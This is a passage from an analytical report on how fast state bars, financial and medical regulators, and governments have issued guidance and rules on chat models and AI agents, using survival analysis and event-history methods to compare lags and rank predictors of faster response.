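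In its earlier comment, Rhode Island told lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, continue their education and meet their training requirements. The comment did not mention technology, and Thomson Reuters' *Technological Competence* listed the state among those that had not adopted the ABA's clause in any form. The new comment adds "the benefits and risks associated with existing and developing technology", a more forward-looking phrase than the ABA's "relevant technology". The court calls the change a clarification, which is fair because a lawyer could hardly have kept up with changes in legal practice since 2012 without paying attention to computers.

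The Rhode Island Supreme Court adopted the comment and interim guidelines on generative AI in one order, *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026), 1,295 days after ChatGPT's release. The advisory guidelines rely on the new comment to explain why lawyers must understand AI's capabilities and limits even if they choose not to use it. They also compare AI with e-mail, which began as a novelty and eventually changed what clients could expect of a competent lawyer.

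AI probably prompted Rhode Island's overdue amendment. The state's chief justice set up a committee on AI and the courts in 2024, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *Executive Order No. 2025-06* (2025) gave it until 27 February 2026 to report its progress. The amendment came 110 days after that deadline. Evidence of a wider effect is weak. Of the twelve jurisdictions that had not adopted the clause when ChatGPT came out, only three have done so since.

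### Why the older lags look too long

E-mail and cloud storage spread slowly, so a lag counted from their release includes years when few lawyers used them. MCI Mail opened to the public in 1983, but in May 1997 a Colorado newspaper still treated it as news that Microsoft refused to hire law firms without e-mail. South Carolina's first opinion on e-mail came eleven years after MCI Mail opened, but more than two years before the same committee called e-mail commonplace. At least eleven states had addressed cloud storage by the end of 2012, when law firms were still divided over using it. In a survey that Maute cites, 45% of respondents approved of moving key applications to the cloud and 46% disapproved. Neither response looks especially late when measured from wide use. Counting from release therefore exaggerates how much faster regulators responded to ChatGPT, which spread far more quickly.

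Vague start dates can bias a lag in either direction. South Carolina's lag for e-mail is eleven years if counted from 1983, but slightly below zero if counted from April 1995, when the last restrictions on commercial internet traffic ended. A researcher could therefore make regulators appear to have sped up since then by choosing 1983, or slowed down by choosing 1995.

Missing documents mostly make the older responses look slower. If there is an earlier opinion on e-mail that nobody has found, the true recognition lag is shorter than the table shows. Even the ABA's list of cloud opinions was incomplete in 2014, when most of the opinions were only a few years old. Ambrogi found three states it had missed, and readers supplied others. Opinion numbers also don't always match the year of publication. South Carolina's 94-27 appeared in January 1995 and Illinois's 96-10 in May 1997. Lists of AI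 guidance have gaps too, but researchers began compiling them while the documents were new.

### Which differences remain

Measuring the time between documents avoids having to choose a start date for each technology. For e-mail and cloud storage, the next table counts from the first opinion listed in the table of technologies. For chat models, it counts from California's guidance.

| Interval | E-mail | Cloud storage | Chat models |
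|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion to tenth jurisdiction | Under 4 years | About 5 years | 188 days |
| First opinion to the ABA's text | About 4 years | 6½ years | 256 days |

The interval to the ABA's text is more reliable than the interval to the tenth jurisdiction, because a missed earlier opinion would only lengthen the figures for older technologies. A missed opinion from the middle of the sequence could shorten the interval to the tenth jurisdiction, though probably not to 188 days. Neither interval accounts for how slowly the older technologies spread. The ABA may have acted sooner on chat models because far more lawyers were already using them, not because its committee had become quicker.

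FINRA allows a closer comparison because it responded to both Facebook and ChatGPT with the same kind of notice, and both products had a public release date. Its notice on generative AI took less than half as long as the earlier one. Across the professions, measured from release, first guidance on chat models came faster than first guidance on e-mail, social media and automated advice, but not faster than guidance on cloud storage or modern telemedicine services, where regulators had written something before the usual start date.

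The last states show no sign yet of a similar gain. By 12 October 2026, 1,412 days after ChatGPT's release, 26 of 51 jurisdictions had confirmed AI guidance for practising lawyers. At the same point after the ABA voted on the competence comment, at least 23 had adopted it. The comparison should favour AI guidance, because a bar committee can often publish advice on its own, whereas a comment usually needs approval from the state's highest court. But each court had a finished clause to adopt, and the AI count probably misses some documents. The remaining states' lags are still right-censored, and a state without AI guidance would not match Rhode Island's delay over the comment until October 2036.

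## Whether the lags are shrinking

Most of the bodies compared below published on agents sooner after the release of ChatGPT agent than they did on chat models after the release of ChatGPT. If the lag for agents is measured from the release of computer use instead, most of them were slower. The typical state bar was no faster from any start date, and it is too early to compare binding rules. A simple average of lags would hide these results because it leaves out every regulator that has not responded.

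### Why completed responses mislead

At the end of 2024, 16 American jurisdictions had published AI guidance for practising lawyers, with a median lag of a little over 500 days. By October 2026, ten more had published, and the median had risen to about 685 days. It rose only because the newly included jurisdictions were slower, and it will rise again whenever another slow one publishes.

Averaging only completed lags understates response times most for the newest capabilities. Six months after a release, every completed lag is six months or less, because slower regulators have not yet responded. The average will therefore tend to be shorter for each new capability than for the last, even if regulators never change their pace.

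Right-censored cases still carry information. A state that had published nothing by day 1,412 has a lag of more than 1,412 days. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and the usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over all response dates up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated chance that a regulator has still not responded t days after the release. On each response date, n is the number of regulators still being followed that had not responded before that date, and d is the number that respond on it. A censored regulator is counted in n through the last date anyone checked on it and is never counted in d.

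### The estimate for state bars

California was the first of the 51 jurisdictions to respond, on day 351, which lowers the estimate to 1 − 1/51, or 0.980. Florida followed on day 415, when 50 had yet to respond, so the estimate falls to 0.980 × (1 − 1/50), or 0.961. Louisiana responded three days later, which lowers it to 0.941.

Several of the later documents are dated only by month or year, so the next table groups the responses by calendar year. The dates come from lists by Vaquill and NetForLawyers.

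| Period | Days since ChatGPT at the end | Waiting at the start (n) | Responses (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 31 December 2023 | 396 | 51 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2024 | 762 | 50 | 15 | 0.700 | 0.686 |
| 2025 | 1,127 | 35 | 5 | 0.857 | 0.588 |
| 1 January–12 October 2026 | 1,412 | 30 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.490 |

The median lag is about 1,300 days, when the 26th response brings S(t) below one half. This is nearly twice the median of 685 days for completed responses alone.

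Here the formula gives the same answer as simple counting, 25 of 51 or 0.490, because all 51 lags start on the same day and the count stops on the same day for all of them. The method becomes necessary when cases start at different times or researchers lose track of some. Researchers must then assume that the cases they followed only briefly would have responded at the same rate as the others.

Of the jurisdictions that had not responded by the start of 2024, 30% did so that year. The equivalent share was 14% in 2025 and 17% in the first nine and a half months of 2026, or about 21% at an annual rate. The difference between 2025 and 2026 is only one or two states, so the slow jurisdictions have not clearly sped up.

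Missing documents are a bigger problem than sampling error, because the data cover all 51 jurisdictions. The State Bar of Georgia lists a Virginia document called "Guidance on Generative AI" that neither tracker includes, so Virginia may have responded before its fee opinion of November 2025. The same list has a 2023 opinion for judges in West Virginia, which means Michigan may not have been the first state to advise its judges.

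The definition of a response matters too. Vaquill also records court documents that say something to lawyers about AI, if only a sentence or two:

- South Carolina's policy for court staff, which reminds lawyers about confidentiality (day 846)
- Vermont's directive for court users (day 1,041 at the latest)
- Arkansas's order for the court system (day 1,107)
- Oklahoma's rule on criminal appeals (day 1,176)
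- North Dakota's public notice (day 1,279)
- Connecticut's filing rule (day 1,301)

Adding these six and Michigan's undated answers to lawyers' questions raises the count to 33 of 51 and lowers S(t) to 0.35. The median falls by four to six months, to 1,135 or 1,176 days depending on when Michigan's answers appeared, but is still more than three years.

### The same bodies on chat models and agents

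The next table compares ten bodies' first substantial documents on each capability. "Over" means the body had no such document on agents by 5 December 2026.

| Body | Chat models, from ChatGPT | Agents, from computer use | Agents, from Operator | Agents, from ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Bar of California | 351 | 569 | 476 | 301 |
| New York State Bar Association | 493 | 739 | 646 | 471 |
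| Oregon State Bar | 794–821 | 467–494 | 374–401 | 199–226 |
| American Medical Association | 336–365 | 587–616 | 494–523 | 319–348 |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | 519 | Over 774 | Over 681 | Over 506 |
| PCAOB | 600 | Over 774 | Over 681 | Over 506 |
| Financial Reporting Council (UK) | 939 | 524 | 431 | 256 |
| FINRA, annual reports | 405 | 413 | 320 | 145 |
| Financial Conduct Authority (UK) | 509 | 763 | 670 | 495 |
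| Monetary Authority of Singapore | 579–609 | 387 | 294 | 119 |

Only three of the ten responded faster to agents if the count starts with computer use: the Oregon State Bar, the Financial Reporting Council and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, whose document is still a draft. Starting with Operator adds FINRA. If the count starts with ChatGPT agent, seven were faster, although the margin is 14 days for the Financial Conduct Authority and 22 days for New York. The American Medical Association's result is too close to determine because only the months are known.

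FINRA's result also depends on which document counts as its response to chat models. Its notice on generative AI took 575 days, and its first discussion of agents took less time than that from any of the three start dates. But the discussion of agents appeared in an annual report, so it is fairer to compare it with the annual report that covered generative AI before the notice. FINRA staff were already discussing that report, the 2024 edition, in the podcast *2024's Must-Read* (2024) on 9 January 2024, so it took at most 405 days. On that comparison, FINRA took at least eight days longer to address agents than chat models if the count for agents starts with computer use.

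FINRA issued a notice on generative AI about 170 days after its 2024 report. Almost a year after it first discussed agents, it had still not issued a notice on them.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) seems likely to take longer this time than the 519 days it took for chat models, whichever start date is used. Even counting from the release of ChatGPT agent, it would have to publish by 18 December 2026 to match that time. Its workgroup plans to report in April 2027, at least 623 days after the release.

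The first responses in each profession are also mixed. For auditors, the lag between the arrival of agents and the earliest known guidance on them was shorter than the lag between ChatGPT and the earliest paper on generative AI, whichever start date is used for agents. For lawyers, Washington's opinion probably came after a shorter lag than California's first guidance, but the opinion is dated only by year. The FSMB has no equivalent guidance on agents for doctors.

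Eight of the ten bodies are in the table because they have published on agents, so the sample is not random. Most state bars that wrote about chat models are missing because no guidance from them on agents has turned up. The same completed-response bias makes the table look too favourable.

### Choosing a start date for agents

The slowdown in the table comes largely from comparing ChatGPT, which was open to anyone, with computer use, which was a test version for developers. A closer match for computer use is the developer access to GPT-3 that OpenAI began offering in June 2020. Counting from then would add about 900 days to every lag for chat models, bringing California's to roughly 1,250 days. All eight bodies that have published on agents would then have responded faster to agents than to chat models. Comparing ChatGPT with ChatGPT agent, the closest match among consumer products, also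 gives shorter lags for agents, though the difference is much smaller.

That is a good argument for measuring from ChatGPT agent, but not a decisive one. Few lawyers or brokers had heard of GPT-3 in 2020. By October 2024 regulators were watching AI closely, and a developer release could come to their attention much sooner. The California Supreme Court asked the State Bar about agents only 36 days after ChatGPT agent came out, so the court may well have been thinking about them before the release, and measuring from ChatGPT agent leaves out that time.

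FINRA's lag for agents would be about 1,000 days if measured from an even earlier start, the ChatGPT plugins of March 2023. The choice of start date can therefore make a regulator appear to be getting much slower rather than faster.

Release dates also differ between countries. Operator was available only in the United States at first, so counting from its American launch overstates how long British regulators had to respond. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, found that Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on one capability index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, although developers there could use the model immediately. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. The paper also found that release delays had generally become shorter.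 If so, measuring from American release dates overstates European regulators' early response times more than their recent ones, which makes the regulators appear to speed up.

Some intervals avoid the problem because they run between two official dates. The State Bar of California says its chair ordered work on generative AI on 18 May 2023, and the bar published guidance 182 days later. The revised guidance on agents took 265 days from the court's letter. By this measure the bar became slower, even though it was revising an existing text. But the second job was larger, because the bar was also drafting comments to six conduct rules.

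First responses have probably become somewhat faster among financial regulators and auditors, where the evidence includes lags that shortened by many months. For lawyers, it is unclear whether responses have become faster or slower. For doctors, the FSMB's timetable suggests they have become slower.

### The typical response

We can compare typical responses fairly by counting the jurisdictions that had guidance for lawyers when each technology was the same age. By 12 October 2026, four had addressed agents: Washington, Oregon, California and Alabama.

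| Start date for agents | Age on 12 October 2026, in days | Jurisdictions with guidance on agents | Jurisdictions with guidance on chat models at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 720 | 4 | 14 or 15 |
| Operator | 627 | 4 | 11 |
| ChatGPT agent | 452 | 4 | 5 |

Fewer jurisdictions have responded to AI agents whichever start date is used, though the gap is only one jurisdiction when counting from the last start date. New York's guidelines were approved 19 days after the cut-off, and including them would make the count five against six.

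The median lag among completed responses suggests the opposite, that lags are shrinking, but it leaves out jurisdictions that have not yet issued guidance. Only four of the 51 jurisdictions have guidance on agents. They took a median of about 520 days after computer use became available, nearly a quarter less than the median of about 685 days for the 26 jurisdictions with guidance on chat models.

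Guidance on AI agents has also spread between states more slowly than guidance on chat models did. Four jurisdictions had advised lawyers on chat models within 69 days of California's first guidance. The fourth jurisdiction to address agents did so at least 134 days after Washington, and possibly more than a year later.

The count of four is a minimum, because neither tracker set out to record which documents mention agents. Two more would reverse the comparison if lags are measured from ChatGPT agent, but it would take at least eleven more if they are measured from computer use. Some bars may also have decided that their advice on generative AI already covers agents. Their lags could then continue indefinitely even though no lawyer lacks advice.

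Lags can also seem to shrink when a regulator covers several technologies in one document, because the newest technology will have the shortest lag. Alabama's bar first wrote about AI in May 2026, in an opinion that covered both chat models and agents. The opinion's lag is 692 days shorter for agents than for chat models only because computer use came out 692 days after ChatGPT.

On this evidence, the typical bar has not become faster to respond. It may have become slower, but the lists' coverage of agents is too incomplete to tell.

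### Other attempts to measure the lag

A comparison of national governments, published online in 2026, had the same problem. For six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein prediction, it looked for the first official recognition and the first binding rule in China, the EU, Britain and the United States. The data run from 2017 to the end of 2025. Governments often recognised a capability quickly, and most of the delay came between recognition and binding law.

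| Jurisdiction | Median time from milestone to binding rule |
|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months, or 31 months in a second analysis |
| EU | Between 32.1 and 62.2 months |
| Britain | Not reached by the end of 2025 |
| United States | Not reached by the end of 2025 |

The two Chinese medians cannot be reconciled. The second comes from an analysis that "collapsed" the milestones, presumably by merging related ones such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the figures for individual milestones don't show how that would triple the median. The EU range is also unreliable, because another passage describes 62 months as a lower bound. Single cases are safer to rely on. For example, China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, 8.5 months after ChatGPT was released.

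The study's later milestones seem to get faster responses, but its author warns that this is probably an artefact. When one law covers two models, the later model has the shorter lag, as happened in Alabama, China and the EU. China's rules took effect 258 days after ChatGPT and 154 days after GPT-4. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, about 32 months after ChatGPT and 29 months after GPT-4. The data also end in 2025, so slow responses to recent milestones have no completed lag to report.

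Failure First, a project on the safety of AI in robots, measured a longer process, from the first public account of a problem to the date when some authority could enforce a law against it. Its *How long does it take for a government to respond* covers 90 problems documented between 2013 and early 2026, such as crashes of self-driving cars and attacks that slip hidden instructions into a model's input. The median time is 2,032 days, about five and a half years.

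But the median covers only the nine of 90 cases that had reached that point. The other 81 cannot all count as slow, since some problems had been public for only months and others for years. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would handle this by including each case only for as long as it had been observable. With so few completed cases, though, the curve might never reach one half, leaving no median to report.

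Failure First also compares its figure with 12 to 36 months for a new aircraft type. The aircraft figure is the time an existing regulator needs to approve a product, whereas much of the AI figure is time spent creating the law and the regulator. Failure First does not test whether later cases moved faster, so its index can't show whether the lag is shrinking.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that controls physical machines, proposes tracking how long institutions take to respond, along with delays in reporting and in compensating for social effects. It calls for pilots of these measures in individual sectors and warns that people could game them. Measures of recognition lags do carry this risk, because a regulator judged on speed could publish a one-paragraph statement within a month and leave practitioners no better informed.

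### Binding rules

Judge Starr's order on chat models came after 181 days and applied only to lawyers in his courtroom. The Northern District of Texas later adopted a district-wide rule, which took effect on 3 September 2024, after 643 days. It requires lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on the first page. Vaquill reports that Starr has since dropped his own certificate requirement, and that the law firm Ropes & Gray was tracking more than 550 orders, local rules and decisions on generative AI by May 2026.

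No state had a binding rule from its legislature or one of its highest courts until 2026. Oklahoma (for criminal appeals only), Florida, Connecticut and California then acted within eight months, the first after 1,176 days and the last after 1,400.

After 1,412 days, 47 of 51 jurisdictions (92%) still had no binding rule. The median lag can't be measured until half have adopted one, which is far off, and some states may never adopt a special rule.

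The absence of such rules for agents does not yet show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Computer use was 720 days old in October 2026, and when ChatGPT was that old, no state had binding rules on lawyers' use of chat models either. Regulators could not be called slower on agents by this measure until January 2028, when computer use will be as old as ChatGPT was when Oklahoma acted. If California's statute covers agents, the first state rule on lawyers' use of them came only 708 days after computer use was released, but that would be another case of one text covering two technologies.

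Utah enacted the first AI statute for medicine much earlier, 469 days after ChatGPT's release. In medicine, the lags for chat models and agents are hard to compare, because laws against therapy by AI alone cover software that acts without a clinician, whether it is a chat model or an agent. No comparison is possible for FINRA, which has written no binding rule specifically for either technology.

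## What predicts a faster response

The best-supported predictor of a fast response is the power to act under existing law without needing many people's approval. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT 120 days after its release, before any American bar, medical board or accounting regulator had advised on it. But many regulators had similar powers and didn't use them. The statistical studies that might explain who moves first cover state legislatures, whose members answer to voters and party leaders, unlike those of a bar's ethics committee.

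### How event-history analysis works

Political scientists once studied why some American states adopt policies early by comparing each state's year of adoption with its wealth, politics and population. They measured those characteristics only once, so they might explain a decision in 1985 with data from 1964. They also couldn't test anything that changes from year to year, such as an approaching election. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, dealt with both problems by using event-history analysis, which was already common in other sciences. The method has four steps:

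1. Divide the period into years, so that each state supplies one observation for every year in which it could still adopt a lottery.
2. Mark the observation 1 if the state adopted a lottery that year and 0 if it didn't.
3. Remove a state once it has adopted. The states that remain are the risk set.
4. Estimate how each factor changes the hazard, here the chance that a state in the risk set adopts that year.

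A state that never adopts contributes a zero every year, so the method uses right-censored cases instead of discarding them. The equation is:

hazard = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a factor, such as the number of neighbouring states with a lottery, and each b is its estimated weight. The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns the total score into a probability between 0 and 1.

The lottery data covered 1964 to 1986 and contained 857 observations, 3.1% of them adoptions. In an election year, a state with poor finances and no neighbouring lottery had a 2.1% chance of adopting one, or a score of about −2.03. Each neighbour with a lottery added 0.25 to the score, so six neighbours raised it to about −0.53 and the chance to 30%. In the year after an election, with average finances, six neighbours raised the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%.

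Berry and Berry concluded that neighbouring states matter more when politicians already have a motive to act. Their equation partly guarantees that result, because it has no separate term for the combination of neighbours and motive, and Φ rises more steeply from a higher starting point. Their main explanation for neighbours' influence is that people can cross a border to buy a lottery ticket, which costs their home state money. This fits professional guidance less well, because few clients would change lawyers over an ethics opinion. A neighbour's example can also reduce uncertainty about what a policy will do, and that could apply to AI guidance.

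Later work with the same method supports a mixed explanation. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964-2007* found that fiscal, political and regional factors all mattered, as did social acceptance of gambling. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), the method also helped move researchers from asking which states are innovative in general to asking which ones adopt a particular policy.

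### What studies of state AI laws found

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applies event-history analysis to states' first AI laws. Its source listed 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, and its main model had 266 observations. The effects below are changes in the odds of a first law (the chance of adoption divided by the chance of no adoption).

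| Factor | Estimated effect on the odds | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of unemployment | 65% lower | Significant at 5% |
| One more point of inflation | 92% lower | Significant at 1% |
| Democratic control of the whole state government | About nine times higher | Significant only at 10% |
| A neighbour with an AI law | About 2.4 times higher | Not significant |
| A more professional legislature | Higher | Not significant |

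These estimates are fragile because the model tests 15 factors on at most 27 first adoptions, while a common rule of thumb is ten events per factor. The 95% range for Democratic control runs from slightly lower odds of adoption to odds about 100 times higher. Inflation was the same for every state in a given year, so its estimated effect is based on about six annual figures and could reflect anything else that changed in those years. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also disrupted legislative sessions. The data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

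Later studies cover the period after ChatGPT but don't measure speed. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* examined more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. A bill was more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with the legislature and governor, if it had many co-sponsors, and if the state had more technology jobs and institutional capacity. Bills were less likely to pass in states with larger economies and better-educated populations.

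In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few AI bills. Younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced more. Their second study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), covered 386 bills and found more failures in richer and better-educated states. The two results are compatible because a state that introduces many ambitious bills will have many failures, but may still pass its first AI law sooner than a state that introduces only one bill.

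The choice of database also affects the results. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* puts the share of AI bills that became law in 2025 below 11%, while Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports 21% from another tracker. MultiState counts 68 new laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and says most concern sexual material. Denford and colleagues had earlier found no enacted bans on sexual deepfakes in their data. Estimates of what helps a bill pass deserve little confidence because researchers disagree so much about which bills passed.

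### Existing powers and Italy's order

The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, and the authority's other members ratified it nine days later. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018, the order temporarily restricted the company's processing of personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

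The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, including a public explanation of how OpenAI used personal data for training, a way for people to object, and an age check. The Garante agreed to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven, and the service returned on 28 April.

Harm to users could also explain why the Garante acted quickly. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had a data breach ten days before the order. A bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) lists the leak among the Garante's concerns, along with unlawful data processing and the lack of a system to keep out minors.

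Other national authorities in the EU enforced the same regulation, and people in their countries used the same product with the same bug, but none of these authorities blocked ChatGPT that spring. This is a partial test, but it suggests that existing powers allowed a response within 120 days but did not make one likely.

According to the comparison of national governments discussed earlier, existing law is the most consistent predictor of a short lag. Italy, which acted under existing law, took 120 days, compared with 258 for China's rules on generative AI and 334 for the American executive order of October 2023. But there are too few cases for a statistical test, and a temporary order against one company, like Italy's, is much easier to issue than general rules. A single judge's standing order on chatbots and California's much slower statute differ in the same way.

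A regulator's existing powers may also be narrower than it believes. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the 2023 breach. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. The ruling concerned the fine, so it doesn't show that the emergency order was unlawful.

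### Public attention

The same comparison of governments came with a study of public attention, which matched worldwide news coverage and Google searches with a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. The events rose from an average of 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 per month afterwards.

Coverage of AI was unusually favourable during this surge, which suggests that regulators may respond to a technology's prominence as well as to alarm about it. The amount of news coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory events once the study accounted for search interest. Search interest predicted more positive coverage (p = 0.006), but coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905).

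Tests of whether attention drives regulation were inconclusive. News, searches, capabilities and laws rose together, so any of them could appear to cause the others. A hand-coded list may also exaggerate the increase in AI policies, because recent ones are easier to find than those from 2016.

Attention explains differences between technologies better than differences between regulators. It may help explain why bars wrote about ChatGPT sooner than they had about e-mail. But every state bar saw roughly the same burst of national news about ChatGPT, so that coverage can't explain why California published guidance in 2023 and Alabama in 2026.

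### Visible harm

Deepfake laws are a larger sample of responses to harm. By 9 January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims, whereas political deepfakes were still rare in campaigns when Kuckuk (2025) briefed Vermont legislators in April 2025. About 23% of the deepfake bills in MultiState's 2025 count became law, compared with 11% of the bills on AI in health care.

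Laws on sexual and political deepfakes differ in the opposition they face as well as in the harm they address. Few legislators want to defend sexual deepfakes, while limits on political speech raise constitutional objections. The laws on political deepfakes also show that states sometimes act on a harm they fear but haven't yet seen.

The timing of state deepfake laws is hard to explain by harm alone. California, Texas and Virginia passed the first ones in 2019, but *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) found a surge of bills only in 2024. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) reports that 82% of all state deepfake laws passed in the two years before July 2025. Most states waited years, until the tools were much better and far more people were talking about them.

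Harm or alarm seems to produce faster action when a few officials can respond alone, as with the Texas judge's order after the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* and the warning to banks about Claude Mythos Preview. *Mata* was the most public failure among the professions, yet the ABA's opinion for lawyers came a week after the PCAOB staff's paper for auditors, who had no comparable scandal.

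### Use within the profession

If regulators waited for wide use, they would respond when similar shares of their professions had adopted AI. The next table compares the first detailed national texts on generative AI from four American bodies with surveys of AI use. The surveys come from the AMA for doctors, FINRA for brokers, Thomson Reuters for accountants and the ABA for lawyers. Most date from around the same time as the texts, but the figure for brokers is from about a year and a half after FINRA's notice, when use was probably higher than at the time of the notice.

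| Profession | National text | Days since ChatGPT | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | FSMB policy | 519 | 38% of physicians in 2023, 66% in 2024 |
| Brokers | FINRA notice | 575 | About 12% of firms in late 2025 |
| Auditors | PCAOB staff paper | 600 | 8% of tax and accounting firms in 2024 |
| Lawyers | ABA opinion | 607 | 30% of lawyers in 2024 |

The four texts came out within 88 days of one another, although reported use ranged from 8% to perhaps half of the profession. The lawyers' text came last despite the second-highest rate of use. On this evidence, the timing of regulators' responses is more closely related to when a capability is released than to how many professionals use it.

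The surveys are not directly comparable because the AMA asks individual doctors about many kinds of AI, whereas FINRA and Thomson Reuters count firms that use generative AI. Four bodies are also a small sample, and all of them may have been reacting to the same public attention.

Professionals' use of AI has kept growing. By June 2026, 81% of physicians reported using it. By December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, double the share a year earlier. Thomson Reuters reported that 26% of legal organisations and 21% of tax and accounting firms used AI in early 2025, and both figures are probably much higher now. Rising use has not brought a matching response from medical boards, most of which had no AI policy in August 2026. By contrast, Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI agents while they were still rare in audits.

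Even a strong correlation between use and regulation would be hard to interpret. In *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools*, Nonnecke (2025) compared the number of AI laws in each state with public interest in ChatGPT. Nonnecke, who works for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, suggests that laws may encourage adoption. But interest in AI could just as well lead to laws, or states with large technology industries could have more of both. Researchers would need repeated surveys in each state to see whether laws or interest usually came first.

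### A model text to copy

The ABA's opinion did not visibly speed up the state bars, even though having a finished text to work from should save a regulator time. California's guidance came out 256 days before the opinion, so the table counts responses over an equal period after each.

| Text | Responses within 256 days | Share of those waiting |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI guidance, November 2023 | 10 of 50 jurisdictions | 20% |
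| ABA's AI opinion, July 2024 | 7 or 8 of 40 | 18–20% |
| Insurance commissioners' AI bulletin, December 2023 | 17 of 51 | 33% |
| ABA's technology-competence comment, August 2012 | 1 of 51 | 2% |

The bars most willing to act had already done so when the ABA published its opinion, so the opinion may have kept the rate from falling. In the other rows, the benefit of a model text seems to depend on who has to approve it. An insurance commissioner can usually issue a bulletin without a vote, while the competence comment generally needed approval from a state's highest court.

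Bars copy wording more often than legislatures do. Kim found that most reuse of wording in AI bills happened within a single state, often when a legislator reintroduced a failed bill, and that copying between states was limited. Mississippi's November 2024 ethics opinion, by contrast, reportedly repeats the ABA's text.

Treating an opinion copied from the ABA, such as Mississippi's, as independent makes a model's estimates look more precise than they are. The date of Mississippi's opinion provides some information because the state chose when to publish, although it couldn't have copied the ABA before July 2024. The opinion's reasoning provides almost none, because it came from the ABA's committee.

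Lists of opinions can introduce further errors. In February 2025 LawSites published a chart that an AI agent had compiled in 15 minutes, and warned that nobody had checked whether it was complete. The chart dates the District of Columbia's opinion to September 2024, five months later than the date in the bar trackers.

### Staff and politics

The evidence on staff and expertise is mixed. Kim found that institutional capacity helped bills pass. In the event-history model by Parinandi and colleagues, the estimate for legislative professionalism was positive but very imprecise, and in their supplementary analysis of how far bills advanced, it was negative.

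The five states with the most lawyers (New York, California, Texas, Florida and Illinois) had all published AI guidance for lawyers by October 2026, compared with 21 of the other 46 jurisdictions. Large bars have more staff to write guidance and more members asking for it, but researchers are also more likely to find what they publish. Size alone did not determine the order, since New Hampshire and Kentucky published before New York, and Texas published after it.

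Party politics matters more in legislatures than among the bars. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) tries to explain why AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan, later became polarised. The bars showed little sign of a party divide at first. When the ABA published its opinion, 5 of the 20 jurisdictions that Kamala Harris won in 2024 had AI guidance for lawyers, as did 6 of the 31 that Donald Trump won. By October 2026 the figures were 13 of 20 and 13 of 31. This gap is noticeable, but it could disappear if the count missed a few documents.

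For federal agencies, politics has affected both when a response came and whether it survived. New leaders at the SEC withdrew the rule on predictive data analytics, and new leaders at the PCAOB dropped most of its pending projects.

### How the predictors rank

The ranking below is a judgement of how strong the evidence is for professional regulators. It does not reflect the size of each effect, which nobody has measured reliably.

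| Rank | Predictor | What supports it | What confounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing powers, with few approvals needed | Judges' orders and Italy's restriction came far sooner than statutes | Visible harm came just before the fastest actions |
| 2 | A model text | Neighbours' influence on lotteries; quick adoption of the insurance bulletin | Approval procedures; the most willing regulators act first |
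| 3 | Public attention | A nearly sevenfold rise in regulatory events after ChatGPT | New capabilities, wider use and harm, all rising together |
| 4 | Visible harm | Quick action by individual judges and officials | Existing powers and publicity |
| 5 | Politics | Studies of legislatures; reversals at federal agencies | State wealth and the type of bill |
| 6 | Staff and expertise | Some studies of bill passage; guidance from all the largest bars | Size, wealth and ease of finding documents |
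| 7 | Wide use in the profession | Little beyond the high use and early policy in medicine | Guidance may itself encourage use |

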